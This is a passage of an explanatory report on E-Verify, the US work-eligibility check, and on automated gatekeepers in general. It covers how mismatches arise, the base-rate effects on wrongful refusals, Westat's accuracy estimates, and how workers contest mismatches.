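# Wrongful rejections and the right to contest them in automated eligibility checks

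## How does an automated gatekeeper such as E-Verify work, and how can it be wrong?

An automated gatekeeper is a system whose output determines whether a person gets access to something, such as a job, a benefit, a vote or an account. Some gatekeepers look a person up in a file, as a citizenship check on a voter roll does. Others make a prediction, as a bank's fraud screen does when it freezes an account over an odd payment. All of them make both false rejections, where the system refuses or flags an eligible person, and false acceptances, where it lets an ineligible person through.

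False rejections also differ in their cause. A record error is a refusal caused by a wrong, missing or outdated fact in a file. An inference error is a refusal caused by a model that predicted or classified badly, with no single false fact behind the result. The difference affects how the person refused can contest the decision, because a marriage certificate can settle a dispute about a surname but no document can disprove a prediction.

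The base rate is the share of ineligible people among all those checked, and it strongly affects how far anyone should trust a refusal. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, dispute it and get it corrected. A right of appeal doesn't help someone who never hears about the refusal. The appeal rate (the share of refusals that the refused person disputes) and the overturn rate (the share of disputed refusals that the operator reverses) give a rough measure of contestability in practice.

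E-Verify, the best-documented automated gatekeeper, is the US government's electronic system for checking whether new hires may legally work in the country. Congress ordered it as a pilot program in 1996. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it with the Social Security Administration (SSA). Most employers can choose whether to use it, but many federal contractors must. Hahn (2025), in *Statement of Jessie Hahn*, counted 22 states that also require it of at least some employers. Hahn is a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes expanding the program without wider reform.

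Nearly 1.4 million employers used E-Verify as of mid-2025, according to Migration Information Source. Jenks testified to a House committee that employers checked 21.3 million new hires with it in the first half of fiscal year 2025, and that 97.8 percent of those workers were confirmed almost immediately. This section is mostly about the other 2.2 percent.

### From the form to the match

Every US employer, with or without E-Verify, must complete Form I-9 for each new hire. The worker fills in the first section by the first day of work, giving their name, date of birth and status: citizen, noncitizen national, lawful permanent resident, or alien authorized to work. The employer fills in the second section within three days, after examining documents that the worker chooses. A passport or a green card proves both identity and the right to work. A worker without either can bring one document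 for identity, such as a driver's license, and another for the right to work, such as a Social Security card. E-Verify also requires the worker to supply a Social Security number and requires a photo on any identity-only document, according to USCIS's *E-Verify User Manual* (2025).

The employer then enters the details into E-Verify, no later than the third business day after the worker starts work for pay. USCIS forbids employers to use E-Verify to screen applicants before hiring them, so a wrong result puts at risk a job and a wage that the worker already has.

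E-Verify first checks whether the name, birth date and number belong together in Numident, SSA's master file of people with Social Security numbers. The file held records on 465 million people, going back to 1936, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) by Westat, the research company that DHS hired to study the program. The matching rules can allow for small differences, such as two swapped letters in a name, but the government keeps the exact rules confidential.

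If a worker claims to be a citizen and the Social Security record matches, E-Verify returns the result "Employment Authorized" and closes the case. If the name, date of birth and number match but the record does not show citizenship, the system searches DHS's naturalization records, and passport records too if the worker presented a US passport.

A worker who declares any noncitizen status has to pass a second match, against DHS's immigration files. The system finds the person by a number from the immigration document, usually the A-number, which DHS assigns to an individual noncitizen, or the number on Form I-94, the arrival record of a temporary visitor. For some documents, E-Verify also displays the government's photo on file, and the employer decides whether it matches the photo on the worker's card. USCIS tells employers not to compare the displayed photo with the worker's face, because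 they should have already compared the face with the document when they completed Form I-9.

E-Verify checks people born in the United States only against their Social Security records, because a citizen's right to work does not lapse. Noncitizens must also pass a DHS check, because their right to work depends on an immigration status that can expire, change or end, and DHS tracks that status while SSA does not. SSA does not learn that someone has naturalized unless that person reports it, so a naturalized citizen with an outdated Social Security record also has to pass both checks.

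Before 2005, E-Verify cleared some noncitizens on their Social Security records alone. USCIS then began to check every noncitizen case. Westat found that in fiscal year 2009 this change stopped 19,000 workers whom the old procedure would have cleared, and estimated that about 18,000 of them had no right to work. The remaining thousand or so were eligible, a small share of the total, but the error was serious for each of them.

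When the details do not match, E-Verify first asks the employer to check for typing errors. If the employer changes nothing and the problem is in the immigration records, the case goes to a USCIS employee who manually searches other databases, and the employer sees the status "E-Verify Needs More Time." DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* (2019) gives the limit for this review as three business days, and USCIS says most answers arrive within 24 hours. In the process Westat described, a worker whose name or birth date failed the Social Security match received a mismatch without any such review.

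### From mismatch to final answer

E-Verify's first negative result is a mismatch, officially called a "tentative nonconfirmation" (TNC). Most of the possible causes USCIS lists are mundane. SSA may have an old surname or citizenship status on file, DHS may have the wrong document number, the photo may not match, or the employer may have typed something wrong. A worker can also get a mismatch from both agencies at once.

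The employer, not the government, has the main duty to tell the worker about a mismatch. It must do so privately, as soon as possible within 10 federal working days, using a document called the Further Action Notice. For years, workers were notified only this way. More recently, National Law Review reported, USCIS began emailing workers directly at the same time if they had given an email address on Form I-9. The address is optional, so some workers still depend entirely on the employer.

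E-Verify's *Sample Further Action Notice* (2025) opens with the reason for the mismatch and a reminder that the worker may well be authorized to work. The worker then checks the details. If the employer made an error, the employer starts a new case with the right information, and the worker doesn't have to do anything else. Otherwise, the worker ticks a box either stating "I will take action to resolve this mismatch" or declining to act and accepting that the employer may end the job.

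The 10 working days run from the date of the mismatch, even if the worker learns of it later. An employer can hand over the notice on the ninth day without breaking the rules, leaving the worker one day to decide whether to contest it. If the worker has not answered by the end of the tenth day, USCIS instructs the employer to close the case, and the employer may then dismiss the worker.

If the worker chooses to contest the mismatch, the employer refers the case in the system, and the worker has eight federal working days to contact DHS or SSA. A worker with a DHS mismatch calls the agency or, in some cases, uploads documents online. A worker with an SSA mismatch usually has to visit a field office with original documents. A worker with both kinds has the same eight days to contact both agencies. A naturalized citizen whose only problem is that SSA could not confirm citizenship can resolve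 it by calling DHS with a naturalization certificate number or an old A-number.

The agencies then have 10 federal working days from the referral to update the case. They can extend this deadline. The employer then sees "Case in Continuance," and USCIS asks the employer to get in touch only after this has lasted more than 60 working days. While the case is open, the employer may not dismiss or suspend the worker, cut pay or delay training because of the mismatch. Without an extension, the slowest path allows three working days for staff review, 10 for notice and decision, and 10 for the agencies, for a total of 23 working days, or more than a calendar month.

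An E-Verify case ends in either "Employment Authorized" or a final nonconfirmation (FNC), after which the employer may dismiss the worker without civil or criminal liability. An FNC means that E-Verify did not confirm the worker's eligibility, not that anyone found the worker had no right to work. Workers get an FNC if the agencies reviewed their case and could not confirm eligibility, but also if they missed the eight-day deadline or never told the employer whether they would contest the mismatch. In the last two situations, no official has looked at the worker's papers.

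The employer's freedom to keep the worker is somewhat unclear. USCIS says that the employer "may" dismiss, and its software lets the employer keep the worker after entering a reason. Hahn describes dismissal as close to compulsory, because an employer that keeps the worker risks penalties for knowingly employing someone without authorization. She also notes that E-Verify has no formal appeal after an FNC.

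E-Verify's confirmation that someone may work is not always permanent either. Since June 2025, USCIS has offered employers a Status Change Report, which flags workers whose authorization the government later withdrew. In August 2026 the agency extended the report to asylum applicants, people with Temporary Protected Status and applicants for permanent residence, according to Visaserve's *E-Verify’s Status Change Report Just Got a Lot Bigger* (2026).

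### Where the errors come from

Any system that compares two records needs a threshold for how alike they must be. Suppose the form has "Maria Garcia Lopez" and the file has "Maria Garcia." A strict threshold will refuse some eligible people over a missing surname, and a loose one will accept some people using details that are only roughly right. Westat notes that changing the threshold to reduce one of these errors often increases the other. Better records can reduce both, but a better threshold alone cannot.

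False acceptances in E-Verify come mainly from a different weakness that no matching rule can fix. The system compares the details on a form with those on file, but it has little means of telling whether they belong to the person presenting them. An unauthorized worker who uses the name, birth date and Social Security number of an authorized one will match. Westat's earlier evaluation, from 2009, estimated that about half of unauthorized workers got through by identity fraud or other fraudulent means. The photo comparison helps only with certain documents, and workers can present others.

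A false rejection in E-Verify is almost by definition a record error, such as a changed surname, an outdated citizenship status or a wrong digit. In principle these errors are easy to correct, because the worker can usually produce a document that proves the mistake. But the correction also requires the employer to hand over the notice and explain it, the worker to act in time, and an official to enter the outcome. If any of them fails to do so, an error that one office visit would have fixed ends in a final nonconfirmation (FNC).

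Researchers use the term "asymmetric burden" to mean that errors affect some groups more often than others and that the person refused suffers consequences that the operator does not. In E-Verify, noncitizens go through a second match that US-born citizens do not, and a worker who is refused has to spend time on the case, gather documents and possibly lose the job.

### Two official measures

E-Verify's evaluators have relied on two numbers, which people often quote together as if they measured the same thing.

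The erroneous mismatch rate is the percentage of workers E-Verify found authorized, at any stage, who first received a mismatch. Westat put it at 0.3 percent for fiscal year 2009. The rate comes directly from case records and roughly measures how likely an eligible worker is to get a wrong first answer, but it counts only the errors that somebody corrected. An eligible worker who never heard of the mismatch, quit, or gave up receives a final nonconfirmation (FNC) and is left out of the calculation. If employers stopped notifying workers of mismatches altogether, the rate would fall towards zero.

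The FNC accuracy rate is the estimated percentage of workers with a final nonconfirmation (FNC) who were not authorized to work. Westat's figure for the same year was 94 percent. This is the relevant rate for deciding how much to trust an FNC, but unlike the erroneous mismatch rate, it cannot come from a simple count.

*Employment Verification* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, shows that in fiscal year 2009 E-Verify confirmed 97.4 percent of new hires immediately and another 0.3 percent after a mismatch. The remaining 2.3 percent, about 189,000 people, received a final nonconfirmation (FNC). They included both unauthorized workers and authorized workers who had not contested the mismatch, and USCIS could not tell GAO how many were in each group.

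In its model, Westat assumed that employers properly informed 70 percent of the eligible workers who got a mismatch, and that 92 percent of those informed contested it successfully, for an overall success rate of about 64.5 percent. Case records show how many workers cleared a mismatch. For every 100 who did, Westat estimated that about 55 other eligible workers did not and received final nonconfirmations (FNCs). It counted everyone else with an FNC as unauthorized.

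Westat acknowledges that its estimate is only as good as its assumptions. If only half of the eligible workers with a mismatch cleared it, the same 100 successes would imply 100 failures instead of 55, and the estimated number of wrong FNCs would nearly double. The 94 percent figure is a reasonable estimate, but it depends heavily on how well employers behave.

### What the base rate does

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ and why the base rate matters. Suppose a gatekeeper checks 1,000,000 people, 2 percent of whom are ineligible. It catches half of the ineligible people and wrongly refuses 0.3 percent of the eligible ones.

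The system refuses 10,000 of the 20,000 ineligible people and 0.3 percent of the 980,000 eligible people, which is 2,940. So 2,940 of its 12,940 refusals, or about 23 percent, are wrong, even though it treats 99.7 percent of eligible people correctly.

If instead only 0.02 percent of the million people were ineligible, there would be 200 of them. The system would catch 100 and also refuse 0.3 percent of the 999,800 eligible people, or 2,999. About 97 percent of the refusals would then be wrong, although the software, the records and the rules had not changed.

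If b is the base rate (the share of people checked who are ineligible), c is the share of ineligible people the system catches, and e is the share of eligible people it refuses, then the share of refusals that are wrong is (1 − b)e / ((1 − b)e + bc). When b is much smaller than e, nearly all refusals are wrong.

The same example can be extended to the contest stage using Westat's assumption that 64.5 percent of wrongly refused people get the refusal corrected, and the further assumption that no ineligible person does.

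| | 2 percent ineligible | 0.02 percent ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people refused | 10,000 | 100 |
| Eligible people refused | 2,940 | 2,999 |
| Share of first refusals that are wrong | 23% | 97% |
| Eligible people who clear the refusal | 1,896 | 1,934 |
| Eligible people with a final refusal | 1,044 | 1,065 |
| Erroneous mismatch rate | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| FNC accuracy rate | 91% | 9% |

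The erroneous mismatch rate is the same in both columns, and it is below the true figure of 0.3 percent because it leaves out people who never cleared their refusals. The FNC accuracy rate falls from 91 percent to 9 percent. Anyone who checked only the erroneous mismatch rate before using the system on a new population would see nothing wrong.

Catching more of the ineligible people barely reduces the share of refusals that are wrong. If the system in the right-hand column caught all 200 of them, 94 percent of its first refusals would still be wrong. To bring that share down to 50 percent while catching 100, it would have to refuse only about 100 eligible people in the million, a false rejection rate of 0.01 percent, or one-thirtieth of its original rate. That rate is hard to reach with records that people update by hand, but a check built for new hires would need it when an official runs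 it on a group such as registered voters, very few of whom are ineligible.

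## Which eligible workers does E-Verify reject, and why?

An eligible worker's chance of getting a wrong first answer from E-Verify depends heavily on citizenship. Westat's overall erroneous mismatch rate for fiscal year 2009 was 0.3 percent, but it was 0.2 percent for US citizens, 0.7 percent for lawful permanent residents and 4.2 percent for other noncitizens with permission to work, a group that includes temporary visa holders, students and exchange visitors. About one in 24 workers in that last group had to sort out a problem with the government to keep a job they were allowed to have.

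Westat took these rates from E-Verify's transaction records. It extracted all 31 million cases that employers submitted between June 2004 and June 2010, removed duplicates and cases sent by mistake, and used the 8.2 million from fiscal year 2009 for most of its analysis. Since it had every case, sampling error hardly matters for the main figures. It also interviewed federal staff and read the logs of a Justice Department hotline, which helped explain why names and dates had failed to match.

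Westat estimated from a model that about 12,000 authorized workers received a final nonconfirmation. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2019), a Washington think tank, put this at about 0.15 percent of all cases that year. Adding the workers who cleared their mismatches brings the share of authorized workers who got a wrong first answer to a little over 0.4 percent.

The model gives all authorized workers the same chance of clearing a mismatch. Workers who have just arrived, or who read English poorly, probably clear mismatches less often than other workers. If so, Westat's estimates understate the wrong final answers in the groups that get the most mismatches.

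Between April to June 2005 and the same months of 2010, the wrongful rejection rate fell from 0.6 to 0.2 percent for citizens but rose for noncitizens. It went from 0.8 to 0.9 percent for permanent residents and from 4.2 to 5.4 percent for other noncitizens, whose rate varied between 3.0 and 7.1 percent over the period. Some of that is noise, because these groups are small, but the combined noncitizen rate also rose, from 1.5 to 2.0 percent.

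Westat attributes much of the difference to two changes in the program. The 2005 decision to check every noncitizen against immigration records produced more mismatches for both authorized and unauthorized workers. In spring 2008, USCIS began searching naturalization records before issuing a mismatch to someone who claimed to be a citizen, which sharply cut the rate for naturalized citizens. Westat considers equal rates an impractical goal because a noncitizen's status can change so often.

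### Naturalized citizens and unusual names

Westat's rates by status put all citizens in one group, which hides the difference between native-born and naturalized citizens. Hahn testified that 3.2 percent of naturalized citizens received a wrong mismatch, compared with 0.1 percent of native-born ones. She cites a page of Westat's 2012 report that doesn't contain these numbers, so they need some caution. The figures she gives alongside them are for April to June 2008, the quarter when USCIS introduced the naturalization search, so the rate has probably fallen since. *Testimony of Rosemary Jenks* (2025) quotes USCIS as saying that the added data cut citizenship mismatches by about 39 percent. Jenks is the policy director of the Immigration Accountability Project, which wants E-Verify to be mandatory.

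For names, Westat did publish rates. These are its erroneous mismatch rates for fiscal year 2009:

| Type of name | Citizens | Noncitizens |
|---|---|---|
| Only one name | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Punctuation in the first name | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Four or more consonants in a row | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Suffix, such as "Jr." | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Long name | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Punctuation in the last name | 0.4% | 0.8% |
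| None of these | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Having a single name roughly doubles a worker's risk of a wrong mismatch. But among workers with ordinary names, noncitizens were still seven times as likely as citizens to get one, so unusual names explain only part of the gap. The table leaves out compound surnames because Westat couldn't identify them in the data. These surnames are common among Hispanic workers, and the staff Westat interviewed said they often cause trouble.

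Three kinds of mismatch accounted for 82 percent of the gap between citizens and noncitizens: E-Verify could not confirm the worker's status, match the worker's name, or find the worker's number.

### Four reasons for most wrong final answers

Four initial problems led to about 79 percent of the final nonconfirmations that Westat estimates went to authorized workers. Some of the checks that flagged these problems also caught many unauthorized workers, but one caught almost none.

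| Initial problem | Share of all wrong final nonconfirmations | Share of final nonconfirmations for this reason that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Could not confirm that a self-declared citizen was one | 35% | 84% |
| Name did not match SSA's record | 33% | 76% |
| Could not find the Form I-94 number | 7% | 6% |
| Name did not match DHS's record | 5% | 95% |

E-Verify rejects some naturalized citizens because SSA files people by Social Security number, while DHS files them mostly by A-number or I-94 number. Suppose an engineer came on a temporary visa in 1983, got a Social Security number, later became a permanent resident, and naturalized in 1992 without going back to SSA. SSA's file still shows temporary permission to work. If it showed permanent residence, E-Verify would clear the engineer. Instead, E-Verify searches the naturalization records, but the system USCIS used from 1986 to 1996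 stored A-numbers and no Social Security numbers, and citizens aren't asked for an old A-number on Form I-9. The search fails even though the government has proof of the engineer's citizenship.

People who became citizens as children, when a parent naturalized, are even harder to find. Most never apply for a certificate of citizenship, which cost $600 at the time, and USCIS databases don't list them as citizens without one. The passport check E-Verify added in 2009 helps few of them, because fewer than 10 percent of workers who claimed citizenship showed a US passport.

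SSA could in principle have kept its own file current, but it was reluctant to encourage people to report a new status before they applied for benefits, because each update requires an office visit and the agency didn't need the information for its main job. In 1994, the commission that first proposed electronic checks recommended a single database. The agencies said then that integration would take five to seven years, but when Westat reported in 2012, neither had a plan for it.

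Most name mismatches at SSA involve names that have changed. In 94 percent of the mismatches that workers cleared, SSA appears to have changed its own record, usually after an unreported marriage, divorce or other name change. Westat suggested that SSA could accept a match on first name and date of birth when the surname differs, but it had no data on how many more unauthorized workers this would let through.

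DHS records could also contain old names. A noncitizen who married had to pay $460 to put the new name on a work permit, so many people presumably didn't. Long names also appeared differently in different files. Westat found that SSA kept 21 characters of a surname, USCIS cards 30 and the I-94 arrival record only 19. A 25-letter surname would appear in full on a green card but lose four letters at SSA and six on the I-94. The two agencies also had different matching rules, and a noncitizen had to satisfy both sets.

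The I-94 problem was mainly slow paperwork. Border inspectors wrote by hand on a paper card, which was mailed to a central facility for data entry, and the record usually took 10 to 14 days to appear. Someone hired soon after arriving might not be in the database when the employer ran the check. Some employers also typed a nine-digit A-number into the I-94 field and added two zeros to make it fit. Leaving those cases out, Westat estimated that less than half a percent of these final nonconfirmations went to unauthorized workers.

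USCIS has since added a database with more timely arrival records and begun to collect passport numbers on Form I-9, according to its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*. The problem is probably smaller now, but Westat's figures predate these changes and nobody has published new ones.

The remaining fifth of the wrong final answers had many causes. Some workers wrote the day before the month in their date of birth, which DHS's matching rules treated as a mismatch until June 2010. For students and exchange visitors, the databases E-Verify searched automatically often didn't show whether their status allowed a particular job. Universities and schools can usually employ them, but about 62 percent of the final nonconfirmations for students at educational institutions, and about 80 percent of those for exchange visitors, went to people authorized to work.

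Software can fail too. USCIS disclosed on E-Verify's website that a technical fault affected cases created from March 23 to 26, 2025, for workers who had presented a green card or a work permit.

### Unauthorized workers whom E-Verify clears

E-Verify clears unauthorized workers much more often than it rejects authorized ones, if Westat's 2009 estimate that it clears about half of unauthorized workers is right. That estimate is not based on a direct count, and in 2012 Westat said the available data didn't let it measure how many clearances went to unauthorized people. If the estimate held for fiscal year 2009, E-Verify cleared about as many unauthorized workers as the 178,000 it refused, or roughly 15 for every authorized worker who wrongly received a final nonconfirmation.

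Some employers made this easier. Westat found that some steered workers toward documents that don't trigger the photo comparison. USCIS staff also described employers who suspected that a worker's papers were fake but submitted them anyway, so that responsibility for the dismissal would fall on E-Verify. When E-Verify cleared a noncitizen but returned a different name from the one on Form I-9, employers asked for a further check only 7 percent of the time.

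A more recent audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), covers the 39 million cases in fiscal year 2019. It found that E-Verify had cleared about 280,000 noncitizens without the photo comparison, and about 613,000 people without checking driver's licenses in the way USCIS requires. Most of these people may well have been authorized to work, so the numbers don't measure false acceptances. The audit also found that E-Verify had cleared nearly 3,000 noncitizens who did not meet USCIS's verification requirements. It had cleared about 4,000 others, whose visas were tied to one employer, without checking that this was the employer hiring them.

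Most workers prove their identity with a driver's license. At the time of the audit, E-Verify could check the details on a license but had no access to its photo, so a forged license with a real person's details could pass.

### What the figures have done since 2009

According to USCIS's own statistics, reported by Jenks, employers checked 43,495,876 workers in fiscal year 2024. E-Verify confirmed 98.32 percent of them almost immediately and another 72,121 after a mismatch. It did not confirm the remaining 657,000 or so. Of these, 234,660 did not contest the mismatch, 7,323 contested it and lost, and 414,966 had cases that were unresolved or still open.

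The table compares that year with Westat's, with fiscal year 2017 as reported by the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group, and with the first half of fiscal year 2025.

| Fiscal year | Confirmed at once | Confirmed after a mismatch | Never confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 97.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 2017 | 98.9% | 0.15% | 0.95% |
| 2024 | 98.32% | 0.17% | 1.51% |
| 2025, first half | 97.8% | 0.19% | 2.02% |

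The share of workers who cleared a mismatch halved by 2017 and has risen slightly since. The share E-Verify never confirmed has roughly doubled since 2017. This could mean that E-Verify is stopping more unauthorized workers or that more authorized workers are failing to clear their mismatches, and it is still impossible to tell which from the published counts. Jenks infers that workers who don't contest a mismatch are generally unauthorized, but a mismatch can also go uncontested because the employer never passed on the notice.

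Westat's old assumption was that 64.5 percent of wrongly flagged workers clear their mismatch. If that was still true in 2024, roughly 40,000 of the 657,000 workers who didn't clear theirs were authorized to work. Nobody has checked whether the assumption still holds.

Supporters of the program often cite much more favorable numbers. The Center for Immigration Studies' *E-Verify Continues To Be Employers’ Best Tool to Verify Employees’ Work Authorization* gives an accuracy rate of 99.87 percent for fiscal year 2021. This figure appears to be 100 percent minus the share of workers who cleared a mismatch, which would count every unresolved case as a correct refusal. NumbersUSA (2025), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, still used the fiscal 2024 rates in a fact sheet it updated in March 2026.

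There has been no independent evaluation of E-Verify's error rates since Westat's 2012 report, which the government didn't release until July 2013. Hahn acknowledged in her testimony that the rates have fallen since then, but said that no current, externally reviewed figures exist. She also cited Los Angeles County's audit of its own cases, which found wrong mismatches in 2.7 percent of them in 2008 and 2.0 percent in 2009. These figures are weak evidence of the national rate because they cover only one employer, but they show how far an individual employer's rate can be from the average.

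### What a national mandate would do

Hahn told the House subcommittee in November 2025 that a national mandate would leave between 193,000 and 521,000 authorized workers having to correct government records or risk losing their jobs. For the lower figure, she multiplied Westat's 0.3 percent rate by the 64.5 million hires in the year to July 2025. For the upper one, she applied the same rate to the whole workforce of 170,778,000, because the Legal Workforce Act, a bill in Congress, would let employers recheck their existing staff. That calculation contains an arithmetic error, and the result should be 512,334, not 521,334.

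The bigger problem is that the rate is old. With the fiscal year 2024 rate of 0.17 percent, the range would be about 110,000 to 290,000. These totals also include workers checked under current practice, and employers already run E-Verify on about 43 million workers a year. A mandate covering only new hires would add around 21 million checks, and perhaps 36,000 workers who get a mismatch and clear it. The upper end assumes that every employer in the country rechecks all its workers, which would presumably happen only once.

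But the rate leaves out authorized workers who never clear their mismatch, and employers forced to use E-Verify might handle mismatch notices worse than those who chose it. Hahn's range is probably too high as a forecast of new mismatches, and nobody has the data to produce a good forecast.

Pressure to use E-Verify is growing even without a mandate. In *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*, Betz and Mizell (2026) reported in November that the administration had flagged 1,579 federal contractors over possible E-Verify compliance gaps, with a deadline of December 16.

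### Whether these mismatches are errors at all

USCIS objects to the word "erroneous." In a footnote to its summary of Westat's report, the agency says it doesn't regard a mismatch as issued in error if the worker later turns out to be authorized, because E-Verify "accurately flagged a data mismatch." On this view, the system works correctly whenever it flags a real difference between a worker's form and the records on file. Jenks similarly says that the vast majority of E-Verify "errors" come from employers' mistakes or from workers' own mismatched data, such as an unreported name change.

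Hahn replies that the burden still falls on the worker, who has often done nothing wrong. She attributes much of the disparity between groups to out-of-date government files, and cites a finding that about 17.8 million records in SSA's master file, or 4.1 percent, contain discrepancies.

USCIS has a point about some of these cases. If a woman changes her name when she marries and tells neither agency, the software correctly detects a mismatch between her form and her file, and only she could have prevented it. The argument is much weaker for the engineer whose naturalization the government granted, or for a visitor whose arrival card was still in the mail, because one part of the government lacked information that another part had created. Westat estimated that unconfirmed citizenship and missing I-94 numbers together accounted for about 42 percent of the wrong final answers.

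The definition also affects what the statistics can show. If a mismatch counts as correct whenever the form and the file differ, E-Verify's error rate stays low no matter how bad the files become. But the legal question is whether the person may work. Westat's measures are at least meant to address that question, though they don't show whether the worker, the employer or the government caused the mistake.

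## What happens when a worker contests an E-Verify mismatch?

Most workers who get a mismatch never clear it. In fiscal year 2017, about 52,000 of some 383,000 cleared theirs, or one in seven, which agrees with the percentages the National Immigration Forum reported for that year. The same calculation gives about one in nine for fiscal 2009, one in ten for 2024 and one in twelve for the first half of 2025.

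These rates prove little on their own, because many of the people who give up have no right to work and so have good reason not to contest. The more important figure is how many authorized workers give up or never learn that there was a mismatch to contest.

Workers who contest usually win. The fiscal 2024 counts that Jenks gave Congress imply an overturn rate of about 91 percent. That rate probably overstates how well the process works, because some of the unresolved cases presumably belong to workers who meant to contest but missed the eight-day deadline. Workers also choose whether to contest, and someone who knows that SSA still has her maiden name has more reason to do so than someone using a cousin's Social Security number.

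The unresolved cases also make the appeal rate hard to determine. Workers are known to have contested 11 percent of all mismatches that year, or 25 percent if the unresolved cases are left out.

### What a proper notice is worth

The best estimate of how many authorized workers wrongly receive a final nonconfirmation (FNC) is still the one Westat used to calculate an FNC accuracy rate of 94 percent for fiscal year 2009. Westat estimated that, with the same databases and matching rules, the rate would have been 99 percent if every authorized worker had heard about the mismatch and how to contest it.

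Westat's chart of that year's final answers shows 190,165 final nonconfirmations. An estimated 178,217 of them (93.7 percent) went to unauthorized workers and 11,948 to authorized ones. This result is sometimes reported with rounder figures, 176,000 correct out of 191,000, but those work out to 92 percent and don't match the chart.

Westat assumed that 70 percent of authorized workers with a mismatch were informed of it and that 92 percent of those informed contested it successfully. Under those assumptions, 11,948 wrong final answers would mean that about 33,700 authorized workers had a mismatch that year. The table shows the estimated outcomes for these workers, then repeats the calculation with every worker informed.

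| Fiscal year 2009 | With 70 percent informed | With everyone informed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized workers with a mismatch | 33,700 | 33,700 |
| Workers whose employer properly informed them | 23,600 | 33,700 |
| Authorized workers who cleared the mismatch | 21,700 | 31,000 |
| Authorized workers with a final nonconfirmation | 11,900 | 2,700 |
| Unauthorized workers with a final nonconfirmation | 178,200 | 178,200 |
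| FNC accuracy rate | 94% | 99% |

The gain of five percentage points looks modest because unauthorized workers make up most of the total. For an authorized worker with a mismatch, the chance of receiving a final nonconfirmation falls from more than one in three to about one in twelve. On these assumptions, about five in six wrong final nonconfirmations went to workers whose employers hadn't properly explained the situation.

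The 99 percent figure is probably a bit optimistic. It is based on the assumption that workers who never got a proper explanation would have done as well as the others if they had got one, but they may well have had poorer English, shorter jobs or worse employers. If only half of them had cleared their mismatches, the accuracy rate would have been about 96 percent, with about 6,900 wrong final answers. That is still far fewer than 11,900, so the conclusion that notice matters doesn't depend on the exact number.

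It does depend on the 70 percent. Westat calculated standard errors for its accuracy rates, but these reflect only chance variation in the share of mismatches that workers cleared, so they would be no larger if the 70 percent were badly wrong.

### Why workers don't hear about a mismatch

Some employers don't understand the program's requirements. Others run the check before the new hire's first day and then have trouble finding the person when a mismatch comes back. Still others knowingly break the rules. Westat mentions employers that delay a worker's training or first day of work until the agencies respond, which is prohibited.

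An employer may keep a worker from starting until the mismatch is resolved, because training someone who may be gone in three weeks costs money and the employer can't tell from E-Verify whether the mismatch is just due to an old surname. But a worker who can't start isn't earning, and might reasonably take another job instead of contesting. The case then ends in a final nonconfirmation, and the statistics don't distinguish that worker from someone who had no right to work.

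Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009) recommended a pilot in which E-Verify would have to clear workers before they started work. This would keep some unauthorized workers off the payroll. It would also make standard a delay that some employers had imposed against the rules, and more mismatches would occur before workers were at the workplace to receive a notice.

Employers faced little risk for breaking the rules. USCIS had a monitoring and compliance unit that searched case records for signs of misuse and then wrote to or phoned employers. By February 2011, the unit's work had not led USCIS to end any employer's E-Verify agreement, and the unit had not referred any employer to immigration enforcement or to the Justice Department office that handles complaints of discrimination in these checks. Westat wrote that without monitoring, employers have little incentive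 to follow procedures they see as against their own interests.

The unit also couldn't tell from E-Verify's records why a worker hadn't contested a mismatch. The records show whether an employer referred a case, but not whether the worker read the notice and gave up or never saw it.

In its 2012 report, Westat therefore suggested that the government write to workers directly, and it considered several sources of addresses. Employers could enter every worker's address from Form I-9, which would burden them, or enter it only after a mismatch, when they might have to retrieve the form again. The government could instead use addresses it already held, but the only database Westat knew of that covered all workers was SSA's earnings file. Its addresses were neither complete nor current, and tax law barred SSA from disclosing them. Letters would also have taken time out of an already short contest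 period. Email was another option, though some workers lacked an email address or regular internet access.

USCIS eventually began emailing workers about mismatches if they had put an email address on the form, which gives those workers a second chance to hear about a mismatch. Nobody has published figures on how many workers get these emails or whether more of them now clear their mismatches. The national share of workers who clear a mismatch has not risen, but it covers both authorized and unauthorized workers, so it can't show whether the emails help.

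By 2012, USCIS and SSA had rewritten the notices in simpler English and translated some into Spanish and other languages. SSA's front-office staff told Westat that most workers who came in brought the documents the letter asked for. That is mildly encouraging, but the staff met only the workers who had received the letter, understood it and found time to visit.

Westat also suggested that USCIS could test a shorter period for contesting a mismatch when a worker seemed very likely to be unauthorized, based on monitoring data. This would probably require a change in the law. A shorter period would take some unauthorized workers off the payroll sooner, but it would also leave less time to contest for any authorized worker who was wrongly flagged, such as someone whose stolen Social Security number had been used at many employers.

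### Contests that Social Security staff never logged

Even a worker who got the notice, told the employer, went to the SSA office and had the record corrected could still be rejected. SSA staff were supposed to enter the result in a tracking system called EV-STAR, which passed it back to E-Verify, but often they didn't. They had recorded no result for 4,628, or 60 percent, of the 7,691 mismatches that workers successfully contested with SSA in fiscal year 2009.

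An automatic recheck, informally called the "11th hour check," cleared their cases. At the end of the ten working days, E-Verify compared the worker's details with the Social Security file again before issuing a final nonconfirmation. If a clerk had corrected the surname by then, the details matched and the case cleared, even if no one had logged the visit.

Without the recheck, those 4,628 workers would have received final nonconfirmations (FNCs), in addition to the 11,948 authorized workers who did. That would have raised the number of wrong FNCs by about 39 percent and lowered the FNC accuracy rate to about 91 percent. The recheck was well worth doing, since it needed no staff and no action from the worker.

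Some of the missing entries were simple lapses. The Justice Department office told Westat that SSA had sent several workers back to their employers with printouts showing that the problem was fixed, while the system still showed nothing. In other cases the clerk probably did not know that E-Verify was involved. A worker who had lost the referral letter, or never got one, might only ask to update a surname, and the clerk's screen did not show that a job depended on it. SSA added an alert for this in April 2011.

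However, the recheck covered only cases that the employer had marked as referred. If a manager told a new hire about a mismatch and the new hire had SSA correct the name the next morning, but the manager forgot to refer the case in the software, the recheck would not run. The worker would get a final nonconfirmation even though the government's records now matched the form. Westat recommended running the recheck on every unresolved Social Security mismatch.

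### What a successful contest changes

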